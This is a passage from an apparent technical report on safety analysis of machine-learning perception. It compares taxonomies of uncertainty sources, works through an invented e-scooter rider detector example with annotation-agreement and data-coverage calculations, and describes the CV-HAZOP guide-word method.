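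They then show all three kinds of uncertainty in one perception system, a camera whose software can recognise only cars and pedestrians. They assume that 60% of the objects it meets are cars, 30% are pedestrians and 10% are something else. This split represents the aleatory uncertainty. For a car or a pedestrian, the software gives the right answer 90% of the time and reports nothing 4.5% of the time. Another 5% represents the epistemic uncertainty, which is the engineers' doubt about how well the software tells the two apart. The unknown objects represent the ontological uncertainty, and the software reports nothing for 70% of them.

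With these numbers, unknown objects make up 10% of all objects but 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.9 × 0.045) = 63% of those that the software overlooks. The probabilities that Gansch and Adee give for unknown objects add up to 90%, so the true figure in their example could be slightly higher than 63%. A deeper problem is that data on cars and pedestrians cannot show whether 10% of all objects are unknown. Giving unknown objects a row in the table also means that the model no longer leaves them out, so the row is best read as a reminder that the list is incomplete.

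### One source can contain all three kinds

The three kinds cut across the seven sources. Each row of this table takes one source and gives a possible example of each kind.

| Source | Aleatory | Epistemic | Ontological |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels (F5) | Labellers make random slips | The developers have rechecked too few labels to know the error rate | Labellers in one office follow an unwritten rule that the developers have never heard of |
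| Sensor (F4) | Noise varies from frame to frame | The developers know the calibration only roughly | The windscreen reflects the dashboard into the camera, and nobody has considered this |
| Scene (F3) | A van happens to hide a pedestrian | The developers have little data on how often this happens | People use a kind of vehicle that did not exist during development |

Unwritten rules like this one occur in practice. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (Gruber, Schenk and colleagues, 2023) discusses experts who read survey answers about people's jobs and assign each job a standard code. Experts from different institutes agreed on 57% of the codes. Within a single institute, agreement was about 71% at one and 84% at another. Coders pick up informal rules from their colleagues, so a model trained on one institute's codes does not transfer properly to another.

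If the developers find out about such a rule, their uncertainty changes from ontological to epistemic, even though the labels stay the same. The kinds of uncertainty are therefore a poor way to classify sources, because the classification changes as people learn more. They work better as follow-up questions about each source. For labels, a team can ask what varies at random, what it knows only roughly, and what it may have left out.

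### The statisticians' objection

Gruber and colleagues doubt that aleatoric (or aleatory) and epistemic uncertainty can be separated cleanly. They define aleatoric uncertainty as Var(Y | x), the variance of the true answer Y when the input x is known, and call everything else epistemic. Under this definition, the uncertainty about a fair die roll is purely aleatoric if nobody measures anything. If someone could measure every relevant physical quantity during the throw, the result would be predictable and the aleatoric uncertainty would be zero.

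The same happens when a car lacks a sensor. Let Z be a relevant quantity that the input does not include. Gruber and colleagues show that

Var(Y | x) = average of Var(Y | x, Z) + average of bias(x, Z)²,

where the bias is the amount by which knowing Z would change the prediction. Suppose that half of all dim shapes of a certain type in a camera image are people. With Y = 1 for a person and 0 otherwise, the variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. A thermal camera would show that half of the shapes are warm, and that 90% of the warm ones and 10% of the cold ones are people. The variance within each group is only 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. The remaining 0.16 comes from not having the thermal camera. Nearly two thirds of the uncertainty that looked irreducible would therefore disappear if the developers added a sensor.

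Wrong labels cause the opposite difficulty. People often assume that more training data will reduce epistemic uncertainty, but Gruber and colleagues show that random labelling errors produce a bias that more data cannot remove. If labellers get 10% of yes-or-no labels wrong, and only 2% of the shapes of some type are really pedestrians, the share with the label "pedestrian" will be

0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.1 = 11.6%.

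A network trained on ten times as many of these images would only learn the wrong figure more precisely.

Gruber and colleagues also reject the idea that aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty always add up to the total. The onion layers add up only because Kläs and Vollmer define data quality as the difference between two error rates, so the sum does not show that the causes are independent. The same blur might harm a poorly trained network much more than a well-trained one, in which case part of the "data quality" layer is really a weakness of the model.

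Gruber and colleagues derive their own categories by first asking what goes wrong when real data depart from the assumptions of probability theory. This gives them omitted variables, errors in the inputs, errors in the labels and data points that are not independent. They then turn to Total Survey Error, a framework that survey researchers use to trace how errors enter between a survey's design and its results. The main list ends with missing data and changes after deployment. They expect readers to find further sources easily, and they note that the categories overlap. For instance, a labeller's identity is an omitted variable that also affects label errors.

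### How two surveys arrived at their categories

Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks*, follow the process from raw information in the world to a network's prediction. Along the way they pick out the five factors that they consider most vital:

- variability in real-world situations
- error and noise in measurement
- errors in the model's structure
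- errors in the training procedure
- unknown data, meaning inputs that do not belong to the network's task

This method resembles Czarnecki and Salay's but relies more explicitly on judgement, and it gives different results. Gawlikowski and colleagues separate a network's structure from its training, which Czarnecki and Salay combine under model uncertainty (F6). They group wrong labels with sensor noise. They have no factor for vague concepts, probably because their process begins with a measurement of, say, a bird, after somebody has decided what counts as a bird.

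Gawlikowski and colleagues assign measurement error to data uncertainty, which they regard as irreducible, and the other four factors to model uncertainty. A developer who finds high model uncertainty therefore still has four factors to investigate. Gruber and colleagues similarly point out that the estimation methods in the survey do not distinguish between the sources. But the factors can separate causes that have similar effects on the output. If a network trained on cats and dogs receives a picture of a bird, its output may be as useless as if the camera had failed, but repairing the camera would not help because the picture is fine.

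In *Uncertainty in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Khan, Beena and colleagues (2026) started from existing studies rather than from a process. The studies covered systems in which software senses and controls physical things, including cars, drones and power grids. They found 2,960 records through database searches and another 12,575 by following citations. After removing duplicates and irrelevant papers, and restricting the database results to selected journals and conferences, they had 186 studies.

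One team member assigned the studies to 16 types of uncertainty according to what the uncertainty affects, mostly by reading abstracts. The team sorted the causes by grouping similar descriptions and merging the groups until eight were left. The whole team then checked the categories together. Studies belonged to 2.3 groups on average.

| Group of sources | Studies out of 186 |
|---|---|
| Environment and physical processes | 108 |
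| Data, sensing and perception | 66 |
| Knowledge, models and decisions | 61 |
| Communication and infrastructure | 61 |
| People | 44 |
| Cyberattacks | 42 |
| Requirements, specifications and testing | 30 |
| Changing operation and limited resources | 21 |

The advantage of this approach is its breadth, since neither the seven sources nor the five factors have a separate place for attackers or dropped network connections. But the counts measure what researchers write about, which may have little to do with how often each cause leads to an error. One journal on industrial computing supplied 72 of the 186 studies. The types are also less helpful than the sources for finding causes. Much of the most common type, uncertainty about safety and specifications (89 studies), is doubt about whether a system is safe enough, which often results from the other types.

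### Four tests for choosing a division

For someone who wants to derive safety concerns, a good division should pass four tests.

One way to test a division is to take causes from incident reports or published lists and sort them into its categories. If many end up under "other", a category is missing. Gawlikowski and colleagues' five factors would have no place for vague concepts, and cyberattacks would fit awkwardly into the three layers. A division that passes this test may still lack a category for causes that aren't yet known.

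**Do two analysts put a cause in the same place?** They should sort the same causes separately and then compare. Simple agreement favours divisions with few categories, because two people who sorted at random, using all categories equally, would agree a third of the time with three categories but only a seventh of the time with seven. A common correction is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

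If we again assume that each category is used equally often, agreement on 80% of the causes gives a kappa of 0.70 with three categories and 0.77 with seven. Khan and colleagues had only one person sort the studies for each research question, so their survey does not show how well two people would agree.

**Does each category suggest questions?** "Labelling uncertainty" prompts questions about who the labellers were, what instructions they had and how often they disagreed. "Model fit" mostly prompts a question about the error rate. "Epistemic uncertainty" prompts the question of what the team knows too little about, which is a good question but gives no hint of where to start.

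**Can someone be responsible for it?** A company can put one person in charge of labels, another in charge of cameras and a third in charge of monitoring the cars on the road, but it would be hard to put anyone in charge of aleatory uncertainty.

### A hard case: the dirty lens

Suppose a car's camera lens gets dirty on the road, but all the images in the development data came from clean lenses. Every way of dividing the sources has a category that fits this cause of uncertainty, and most have more than one.

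| Division | Where the dirty lens could go |
|---|---|
| Czarnecki and Salay's seven sources | Sensor properties (F4), development coverage (F2) or operational domain uncertainty (F7) |
| Kläs and Vollmer's three layers | Data quality or scope compliance |
| Gansch and Adee's three kinds | Ontological before anyone thinks of dirt, epistemic afterwards, and aleatory for where the dirt happens to land |
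| Gruber and colleagues' sources | Errors in the inputs or changes after deployment |
| Gawlikowski and colleagues' five factors | Measurement error or real-world variability |
| Khan and colleagues' eight groups | Sensing, the environment or infrastructure |

Gerber and colleagues place a dirty lens under data quality, as something that can happen within the intended scope. An analyst could also justify placing it under scope compliance, because Kläs discusses unrepresentative test data under that heading. The choice affects the numbers. In the earlier example, the detector had a 7% error rate within its scope and a 95% chance of being within that scope. Suppose the 7% came from tests with clean lenses, and the lens is dirty for 3% of the driving within the scope.

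If the team treats dirt as out of scope, the chance of being in scope falls to 0.95 × 0.97 = 92.15%, and the bound on the error rate rises from 11.65% to 14.3%. If the team treats dirt as a matter of data quality, it has to test the detector with a dirty lens. If the error rate in that test were 40%, the average within the scope would be 0.97 × 7% + 0.03 × 40% = 8.0%, and the bound would be 12.6%. Both options are defensible, though the second gives a tighter bound and requires collecting dirty images. The mistake would be for each of two analysts to assume that the other had dealt with the lens, because the bound would then stay at 11.65% without justification.

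Gawlikowski and colleagues' factors raise a different problem, because the dirt could be classed as measurement error, which would make it irreducible, or as real-world variability, which would make it reducible. Both classifications are partly right. Training on dirty images may teach a network to cope with a thin film of dust, but no amount of training will recover a pedestrian completely hidden behind a lump of mud.

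The seven sources do worst on agreement here, since three analysts could put the dirty lens in three different places, but they do best on the other tests. Under sensor properties, the hardware team would ask how dirt changes the image and whether the car can detect and remove it. Under development coverage, the data team would ask why there are no images taken through a dirty lens and how many it needs. Under operational domain uncertainty, the people who monitor the cars would ask how often lenses get dirty. All of these questions need answers, and a division with a single place for the dirty lens might have prompted only one of them.

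Overlap does little harm while a team is searching for causes, because a team that can find the dirty lens in three ways has three chances to think of it. Overlap becomes a nuisance when the team starts counting causes or assigning work. Each cause then needs one main entry and one owner, with cross-references to the other places where it came up.

The divisions can also be used together. A list that follows the development process, such as the seven sources, is the most promising starting point for a search. The three kinds of ignorance add further questions about each source, and the layers help turn the answers into an error rate. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a German specification on uncertainty in machine learning, makes a similar choice: it covers the sources and layers of uncertainty in its main text and leaves the aleatoric and epistemic types to an annex included only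 for information. This is modest support for putting sources first, since one of the specification's examples uses an uncertainty wrapper, so the preference may come from the same group of researchers.

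## Deriving concerns from the sources, step by step

Czarnecki and Salay identify sources of uncertainty but do not derive safety concerns from them, and guidance that calls for this next step can lack a method for it. In its guidance page *Identifying machine learning deviations*, the Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York asks developers to identify whatever might make a machine-learning component deviate from its required behaviour, but the "Practical guidance" section contains only the words "To be determined".

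The procedure below takes its seven sources of uncertainty from Czarnecki and Salay, its method for tracing effects from work on ISO 21448, and its rules for sorting and assigning concerns from two existing catalogues. The combination has no track record, so a team that uses it should expect to adjust it.

1. Fix the task and the ODD.
2. Draw the pipeline and mark the seven sources on it.
3. At each source, ask what could be missing, ambiguous, wrong or changed.
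4. Follow each answer to a wrong output.
5. Write down the concern, with a measure and an owner.
6. Merge duplicates.

The worked example is a camera-based detector in a city car that encounters people on and beside electric scooters. The team is invented, and so are its numbers, except those attributed to a named source.

### Fixing the task and drawing the pipeline

The detector has to draw a box around every person on or near the road and label each one as a pedestrian or a rider. Planning software uses the label to predict where the person will go. The ODD is city streets with speed limits of up to 50 km/h, day and night, in dry or wet weather but not snow.

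If a scooter rider is labelled as a pedestrian, software may underestimate how far the rider will travel. *E-Scooter Rider Detection and Classification in Dense Urban Environments* (Gilroy, Mullins and colleagues, 2022) points out that scooter riders look much like pedestrians but can reach 45 km/h. In *nuScenes* (2020), which describes a public dataset from Boston and Singapore, moving pedestrians average 1.3 m/s. Software that applies this average to a rider will predict 2.6 metres of travel in two seconds, but a scooter at 20 km/h will cover 11 metres.

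A team can easily define the task too narrowly. If it writes only "detect pedestrians", it leaves riders to another team, which may be thinking about cars and bicycles rather than riders. The task description should name the component responsible for each kind of person, even when that is not the component being described.

The pipeline runs from the definition of a pedestrian through recording, labelling, training and testing to the car on the road. The number of steps to divide it into is a matter of judgement, but a step is worth splitting if its parts can fail separately and need different repairs. For example, *Detection of E-scooter Riders in Naturalistic Scenes* (Apurv, Tian and Sherony, 2021) describes a system with two networks. The first detects people and puts a box around each one. The software then triples the width of each box and extends it downwards to include any scooter,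 and the second network classifies whether the person is riding one.

In their test on 171 riders, the system identified 127, labelled 13 as pedestrians and missed 31. The first network had failed to detect any of those 31, so a better scooter classifier could not have recovered them. A diagram showing the system as a single box marked "model" would not have separated these misses from the 13 mislabelled riders.

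Next, the team asks the four questions at each of the seven sources, 28 in all. The guide words are "missing", "ambiguous", "wrong" and "changed". Some questions yield no concern (it is hard to say what would be ambiguous about a camera's resolution), but the team should record those too, because a blank might mean that nobody asked.

### Who counts as a pedestrian (F1 and F5)

Suppose a scooter rider is waiting at a red light with one foot on the ground. *Ambiguous Annotations* (Schwirten, Scholz and colleagues, 2024) describes a widely used rule that classes anyone with at least one foot on the ground as a pedestrian. In *MicroVision* (Rasch and Pai, 2026), a dataset of street images from Gothenburg, the same person would be an "e-scooterist", because that class includes riders who have stopped.

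Published rules also differ on how to label someone pushing a vehicle. Rasch and Pai draw two boxes, one for the pedestrian and one for the vehicle. Scale, a data-labelling company, instructs its labellers to draw one box around both. Its instructions also put people on scooters under "Pedestrian with Object" and people on non-motorised scooters under "Wheeled Pedestrian", so a child on a kick scooter fits both classes. *Mixed Signals* (2025), another driving dataset, has a separate class for small personal vehicles such as electric scooters and limits pedestrians to people travelling on foot.

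Most of these rules would work if everyone followed the same one. Problems arise when a team's guide doesn't cover the point, or when the team trains on several datasets whose rules conflict.

To find out whether its own guide is clear, the team has two annotators look at 1,000 cropped images and decide whether each shows a pedestrian. They agree on 480 pedestrians and 440 non-pedestrians. They disagree on the other 80, and each annotator answers "pedestrian" for 40 of these. Observed agreement is therefore 0.92. Each annotator has answered "pedestrian" 520 times, so chance agreement is 0.52² + 0.48² = 0.5008, and Cohen's kappa is

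κ = (0.92 − 0.5008) / (1 − 0.5008) = 0.84.

This figure looks respectable. Rasch and Pai report 0.824 for three annotators on 258 images, though they compared boxes in five classes, so the figures are only roughly comparable. But a single kappa can hide a cluster of disagreements. Suppose 150 of the 1,000 images show scooters, and these include 60 of the 80 disputed images.

| | Images with scooters | Other images |
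|---|---|---|
| Images | 150 | 850 |
| Disagreements | 60 (40%) | 20 (2.4%) |
| Kappa, if about half of each group are pedestrians | 0.20 | 0.95 |

Annotators who are careful with 850 images are unlikely to be careless whenever an image contains a scooter. The errors therefore come more from the definition (F1) than from the annotators' lack of care (F5), and telling them to concentrate would help little.

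Before settling on F1, the team should check whether the scooter images are just harder to see. Rasch and Pai's annotators agreed much better on large parked scooters (a kappa of 0.897) than on small ones (0.670), which points to visibility as the cause. If the team's annotators still disagree about large, sharp images, the definition is the more likely cause. Sometimes both contribute. The one-foot rule is clear, but as Schwirten and colleagues show, annotators can't apply it when a parked car hides the rider's feet.

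The team can add rules to the guide, but Schwirten and colleagues warn that annotators cannot remember every rule in a long guide, so the guide becomes a source of errors. The team can reasonably stop adding rules when the remaining disagreements no longer cluster around one kind of case. For riders, a clear rule seems to be enough. Rasch and Pai's annotators reached a kappa of 0.938 on e-scooterists, higher than on any other class.

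The other 20 disagreements provisionally belong under F5. In *Attribute Annotation and Bias Evaluation in Visual Datasets for Autonomous Driving* (2023), four of five annotators marked one person as a pedestrian and another as a cyclist. The first annotator gave the opposite answers, probably because they had mixed the two people up. With only two annotators, the team would have seen the disagreement but not who was wrong. The study also describes "soft" disagreements, which are not slips because the image does not settle the question.

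A different problem arises when objects are missing from the labels. Apurv and colleagues trained on boxes produced by their first network instead of boxes drawn by hand, so any rider that network missed never entered the training set. In the later test, many of the riders it missed were far away. Rasch and Pai also used a network to propose labels, but three people corrected them, and the researchers then reviewed every case where a newly trained model's output differed from the corrected labels. This is much safer, although a reviewer can still miss a distant rider whom neither the network nor the first annotator marked.

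### What the data leave out (F2)

The team describes each scene by five features:

- light: day, dusk or dark
- the person: on foot, pushing a scooter, standing beside one or riding one
- occlusion: none, partial or heavy
- road surface: dry or wet
- direction of view: front, back, left or right

These give 3 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 4 = 288 combinations. The dataset contains 216 of them, or 75%. This figure means little until the team looks at the 72 missing combinations. Riding accounts for a quarter of all combinations, so a dataset with every combination except those with riding would also score 75%.

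The team also has to decide how finely to divide the scenes. To show with 95% confidence that a detector misses fewer than 1% of people in one combination of feature values, a test needs about 300 independent examples without a miss. All 288 combinations would need 86,400 examples, and a sixth feature with five values would raise the total to 432,000. Adding a value makes sense only if the team expects the detector's error rate, or the consequences of an error, to differ in scenes with that value.

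Features cover only what somebody has thought of. For everything else the team relies on having recorded enough. If a condition occurs in 1 of every 10,000 scenes, the probability that 20,000 independent samples do not contain it is

(1 − 1/10,000)^20,000 ≈ e⁻² ≈ 13.5%.

Reducing this to 1% takes about 46,000 samples. Even when the condition is present, two or three examples are rarely enough to learn from or test on.

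The assumption that the images are independent is weak, because cameras record many images of the same event. Apurv and colleagues had 9,475 training images of riders, nearly all of them from at most 83 encounters. Suppose the team's 20,000 images come from 500 drives with 40 images each, and the rare condition either lasts a whole drive or does not occur in it. The team then had only 500 chances to record the condition, and the probability that they missed it is about 95%. They should count encounters or drives instead of images.

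Public datasets can contain very few scooter riders. The data card *NuScenes Dataset* lists 208,240 boxes around adult pedestrians and 395 around people in the "personal mobility" class, the closest class to scooter riders. The dataset's detection task excludes most classes with few annotations, including this one. A detector's official score therefore doesn't measure how well it finds these people, so the gap in the test data needs its own entry, separate from the one for the training data.

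Repairs elsewhere can open new gaps in the data. Schwirten and colleagues measured how ambiguous an image is from people's answers to the question whether it shows a human being. If u is the share who cannot tell, and p is the share of "yes" among the definite answers, the ambiguity is

α = 1 − (1 − u) × |2p − 1|.

With six "yes", two "no" and two "cannot tell", α is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. The researchers used a model to estimate the answers for a large pedestrian dataset and removed training images with an α of 0.65 or more. The detector then raised fewer false alarms, and its overall scores improved on most tests. But it missed slightly more people, especially partly hidden ones, because the ambiguous images removed from training often showed hidden people. A team that cleans up its labels this way should ask the F2 questions again.

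### What reaches the camera (F3 and F4)

*The SET Perceptual Factors Framework* (Williams, 2025) sorts the causes of uncertainty from the scene and the sensor into the car itself, the environment and the target. It then draws a tree from these, through factors such as glare or motion blur, to the detection task. Glare, for example, arises when sunlight (environment) shines into the camera (the car itself) and washes out the vehicle ahead (target). The tree is helpful because it shows that a factor like glare has several causes, and therefore several places to intervene.

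In the scooter example, the main problem in the scene is occlusion. A parked car can hide the scooter but leave the rider's upper body visible, and it looks like a pedestrian's. Gilroy and colleagues tested detectors on 1,130 images with 0 to 99% occlusion, many made by pasting objects over riders. Accuracy generally fell as occlusion rose. Their method, which enlarges the search area when a person's bounding box looks too short, reached 59.9% accuracy overall, against 43.9% for Apurv and colleagues' method.

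The camera's resolution has a similar effect. At 50 km/h, a car that takes one second to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 30 metres to stop. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, as in the earlier example, a 5 cm wide steering column spans less than two pixels at that distance, although the rider is 60 pixels tall. The image has enough detail to detect a person but hardly enough to identify what the person is standing on.

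Long exposures also blur moving objects. The cameras behind the nuScenes dataset expose each image for up to 20 milliseconds. In that time, a scooter crossing at 20 km/h moves 11 cm, which blurs it across nearly six pixels at a distance of 20 metres. A pedestrian blurs across little more than one pixel. Long exposures at night therefore blur riders more than the pedestrians who make up most of the training data.

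At this stage, teams often record a symptom as a cause. For example, "the detector is poor at night" is a well-supported observation, but it describes a symptom. *nuScenes* reports that two camera-based detectors scored 55% and 58% lower on night scenes than on the whole validation set, and that a lidar-based detector scored 36% lower. Several sources could contribute to these drops: the scene reflects less light (F3), the camera exposes for longer (F4), the night recordings contain few objects (F2), and annotators struggle to label objects they can barely see (F5). A remedy for one source may not address another. Better headlights, for example, would not make up for a lack of night-time recordings.

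### What the network learned and what changes later (F6 and F7)

In 2021, Apurv and colleagues observed that the best detectors found scooter riders but classed them as pedestrians. Five years later, the best detector in Rasch and Pai's test scored 0.889 on e-scooter riders and 0.629 on pedestrians. The score runs from 0 to 1 and reflects both how well a detector finds people and how accurately it draws boxes around them. Part of the gap arises because many of the pedestrians were small and distant, but the detector also scored higher on riders than on pedestrians of similar size in the image.

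Their dataset has a rider class with 5,091 examples, so the earlier failure probably had more to do with definitions and data than with any limit of the networks. Although the new result comes from one city, mostly in daylight and good weather, a team should still examine F1 and F2 closely before it assigns anything to F6.

Something does remain for F6. Abrecht and colleagues note that a standard training loss does not account for some confusions being more dangerous than others. Combined with imbalanced data, this pushes doubtful cases towards the common class. Suppose a rider is ten times as likely as a pedestrian to produce a particular blurred shape. If the training data have 527 pedestrians for each rider, as the box counts in the nuScenes data card suggest, a well-trained network should give "rider" a probability of 10 / (10 + 527), or less than 2%. On a street with 20 pedestrians for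 each rider, the correct probability would be 10 / (10 + 20), or 33%.

Under F7, the useful question is what could have changed since the recordings were made. The nuScenes sensors were recalibrated about twice a week, which no customer will do. Suppose the camera sits 1.4 metres above the road and the software estimates distance from where a person's feet appear in the image. If the camera has tilted by half a degree, the software may place someone 30 metres away at 37 metres, or at 25 if the tilt is in the other direction.

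The streets change as well. Rasch and Pai left out monowheels and slow mopeds because they were rare in Sweden. That was sensible for a dataset of that size, but a car may be on the road for fifteen years, and these vehicles could become common in that time.

### Following the effect to a wrong output

An answer to one of the questions is a candidate, and it becomes a concern only if it could plausibly lead to a wrong output or hide one. With the unclear guide, annotators label waiting riders inconsistently, so the network learns a blurred boundary between riders and pedestrians, and the car labels a rider at a red light as a pedestrian. When the light changes, the planning software predicts walking pace, but the scooter pulls away.

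*STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) adds two useful refinements to the ISO 21448 chain. The first is to describe dangerous errors as patterns over time, such as the total time the detector loses an obstacle during an approach. As in the DENSO case study, one missed frame does little harm, but repeated misses can cause a crash. A random slip by an annotator will probably cause scattered errors. A missing rule about waiting riders is worse, because the detector may get the same rider wrong in every frame.

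The second refinement is to sort the conditions in a scene by what they affect. An obstacle in the lane affects both the camera image and the chance of harm. Its colour affects only the image, and the grip of the road affects only the chance of harm. To derive perception concerns, the team can concentrate on conditions that affect the image. The others help it decide which concerns are urgent.

A team can also work backwards from known errors, preferably after splitting the test results. In nuScenes, one lidar-based detector scored about 1% on bicycles. When the researchers counted only bicycles on roads and sidewalks, the score rose to 30%. They think the other bicycles were mostly parked and partly hidden. A team that saw only the first score might have started redesigning the network.

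Confusing riders and pedestrians can cause harm even when the system misses no one. Gilroy and colleagues warn that it can also trigger needless emergency braking, and the car behind may then hit the braking car.

### Wording a concern

A well-worded concern states a specific flaw and the weakness it may cause. For example, "The labelling guide does not state whether a rider with one foot on the ground is a pedestrian, so the detector may confuse waiting riders with pedestrians." Three kinds of bad entry are common.

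| Draft | Problem | Better |
|---|---|---|
| "There is no radar to confirm what the camera sees" | It names a countermeasure | "At 30 metres, a scooter's steering column is less than two pixels wide" |
| "Labelling uncertainty for scooters" | It restates the source | "Annotators accept a network's proposed boxes, including its omissions" |
| "Riders are missed at night" | It is a symptom | "Long exposures at night blur riders more than people on foot" |

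An entry that begins with "no" or "lack of" often describes a missing countermeasure rather than a concern. The concern can be found by asking what would go wrong without that countermeasure. Abrecht and colleagues separate the two partly because concerns carry over from one project to the next, while a countermeasure usually depends on the particular system. An entry that would be equally true of any detector is probably just the name of a source. If two departments could propose different repairs and both might be right, the entry is likely to be a symptom.

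When a concern describes a symptom, the team has to keep asking why it occurs, and the questions could continue indefinitely. For example, the labels are wrong because the annotators hurry, and the annotators hurry because the contract pays by the image. The team should stop at the first cause that somebody on the project can both measure and change. If the project negotiates the contract, that cause may well be the contract.

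*AI Hazard Management* (Schnitzer, Hapfelmeier and colleagues, 2023) provides a useful scheme for choosing the measure and the owner. It classifies each root cause by the stage at which it arises, its nature and its level, so that a team can tell when to deal with it, how, and who should do so. Developers measure technical causes numerically. For example, they measure overfitting, where a network has adapted too closely to its training examples, by the gap between the network's scores on training and validation data. Causes that lie in people's decisions, such as a poor choice of model, are hard to quantify, so the developer has to write down the reasons for the decision.

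The AI system's developers address causes of uncertainty inside the system, but causes that affect the whole application also require experts in the field. The definition of a pedestrian affects the whole application because the people who write the planning software also have to work with it.

The measure should be as specific as the concern. Williams recommends statements such as "detection probability drops to 90% in heavy rain" instead of vague assurances. The team should also set the acceptable limit before it sees the result, or it will tend to set the limit just below whatever the detector achieved.

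### Merging duplicates

Like the dirty lens, many concerns come up under more than one source. Poor calibration appears under F4 and F7, and a shortage of riders after dark appears under F2 and F6 (what the network has failed to learn). The team can merge two entries if they have the same cause, owner and repair.

Otherwise it should keep them apart, even when they look alike. The same monitoring software may detect both changes in the outside world and differences in how cameras record it, but Abrecht and colleagues list the two separately because engineers cannot control changes in the outside world. For the same reason, new kinds of scooter and badly calibrated cameras stay separate here.

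The search can stop when a second person goes through the 28 questions and adds no concern that remains after merging. There may still be causes that none of the questions would bring to mind. For the scooter example, the result is a catalogue of twelve concerns.

| Source | Concern | Possible wrong output | Measure | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | The guide does not state whether a rider with one foot on the ground is a pedestrian | Waiting riders labelled as pedestrians | Kappa on scooter images alone | Specification lead |
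| F1 | The guide does not state whether the box around someone pushing a scooter includes the scooter | Boxes of the wrong size | Overlap between annotators' boxes for these people | Specification lead |
| F2 | The training data contain few separate encounters with riders after dark | Missed riders at night | Encounters per combination of features | Data lead |
| F2 | The test data contain too few riders to reveal a weakness | None directly, but the test score looks too good | Upper bound on the miss rate for riders | Test lead |
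| F3 | Parked cars hide the scooter but not the rider's upper body | Riders labelled as pedestrians | Confusion rate by degree of occlusion | Perception lead |
| F4 | At 30 metres, a scooter's steering column is less than two pixels wide | Riders labelled as pedestrians | Confusion rate by distance | Camera lead |
| F4 | Long exposures at night blur riders more than people on foot | Missed riders at night | Miss rate by exposure time and speed | Camera lead |
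| F5 | Annotators accept a network's proposed boxes, including its omissions | Missed distant riders | Extra riders found when people label a random sample from scratch | Labelling lead |
| F5 | Annotators mix up neighbouring people in crowded scenes | Scattered wrong labels | Error rate in a rechecked random sample | Labelling lead |
| F6 | Training treats all confusions alike, and pedestrians far outnumber riders | Doubtful riders labelled as pedestrians | Confusion rate in each direction on equally clear images | Training lead |
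| F7 (also F4) | Cameras in customers' cars drift out of calibration | Wrong distances | Calibration error at service visits | Service lead |
| F7 | New kinds of personal vehicle appear after release | Riders missed or labelled as pedestrians | Unfamiliar vehicles per 1,000 hours of reviewed driving | Monitoring lead |

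## Generating hazards with guide words in the CV-HAZOP study

The 28 questions in the scooter example came from combining four guide words with seven sources. Guide words originate in HAZOP (hazard and operability analysis), a method that chemical engineers have used for about fifty years to look for dangers in a plant before it opens. In 2015, Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues applied the method to computer vision on a much larger scale in *CV-HAZOP*. They produced 947 entries and then tested whether the listed hazards make algorithms perform worse.

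### How a HAZOP works

A HAZOP needs a team of specialists who know the plant well. Qi, Conmy and colleagues describe the steps in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*. The team agrees on the scope, divides the system into elements, considers how each element could deviate from its intended behaviour, and then looks for causes, hazards and remedies.

Suppose a pipe carries cooling water to a reactor. One of its parameters is flow, and the guide word "no" gives "no flow". The team asks how that could happen (a pump stops, or someone closes a valve), what would follow (the reactor overheats) and what would help (an alarm, or a second pump). "Reverse" gives a flow in the wrong direction, which might carry chemicals back into the water supply. "Other than" means the pipe contains something other than water, which an engineer thinking about pumps could easily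 overlook.

The method assumes that problems arise only when something departs from the design. This works better for a pipe than for a street, because somebody specified the pipe's flow but nobody specified how much light the street should have. Zendel and colleagues address this by comparing the scene with what is "expected", a word that appears in many of their entries. They leave it to the analyst to decide what counts as expected for a given system.

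They also considered two other standard methods. Failure modes and effects analysis starts from the ways each component can fail, and fault tree analysis starts from a known bad event and works back to its causes. They chose HAZOP because it is feasible when people know little about the system at the outset, and because its guide words give analysts ideas.

### Following the light

Zendel and colleagues needed a model that would fit almost any vision system, so they modelled the flow of information. Light leaves a source, passes through a medium such as air or water, bounces off objects and reaches a camera, which turns it into digital data for an algorithm. Information can be lost at every step, and they define a hazard as anything that causes such a loss. They assign each hazard to the step where the loss first occurs, even if its effect shows up only in the algorithm's output.

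This gives seven places, which they call locations:

- light sources
- the medium
- the individual object
- several objects together, which can hide or reflect one another
- the camera's optics and mechanics
- the camera's electronics
- the algorithm

Each location has its own parameters. The medium's are transparency, spectrum, texture, wave properties and particles. The team combined the 52 parameters from all locations with 17 guide words, counting each pair such as "faster/slower" as one. Seven of the guide words are standard in every HAZOP: "no", "more", "less", "as well as", "part of", "reverse" and "other than". The other ten, such as "behind", "spatial periodic" and "early/late", deal with space and time.

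This gave 52 × 17 = 884 combinations. At least three authors worked through each location, and then the contributors compared and discussed their answers. The exercise took a year. A combination counted as meaningful if any one contributor found an interpretation, which favours breadth over agreement.

### From a guide word to a hazard

To generate an entry, an analyst interprets a combination, then works out the consequence and the hazard. For example, "more" applied to the intensity of a light source means that the light is stronger than expected. The scene then receives too much light, and the camera overexposes whatever the light falls on. Applying "spatial periodic" to the positions of objects gives a less obvious hazard. The objects stand at regular intervals, like fence posts, and an algorithm may mistake one for the next.

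| Location and parameter | Guide word | Meaning | Consequence | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light source, intensity | More | The light is stronger than expected | Too much light in the scene | Overexposure of lit objects |
| Object, texture | No | The object has no texture | It looks uniform | The algorithm finds no reliable matches |
| Objects, positions | Spatial periodic | Objects stand at regular intervals | Similar objects form a regular pattern | The algorithm confuses individual objects |
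| Electronics, exposure | Less | The exposure is shorter than expected | The sensor captures less light | Underexposure hides details |

There are more entries than combinations because one combination can have several meanings. In the *CV-HAZOP Checklist*, "no" applied to the position of a light source can mean that the position is unknown, in which case an algorithm may mistake a shadow for an object. It can also mean that the source has no finite position because it is practically infinitely far away, like the sun. Other combinations have no meaning, such as "close" or "remote" applied to the properties of a camera's electronics.

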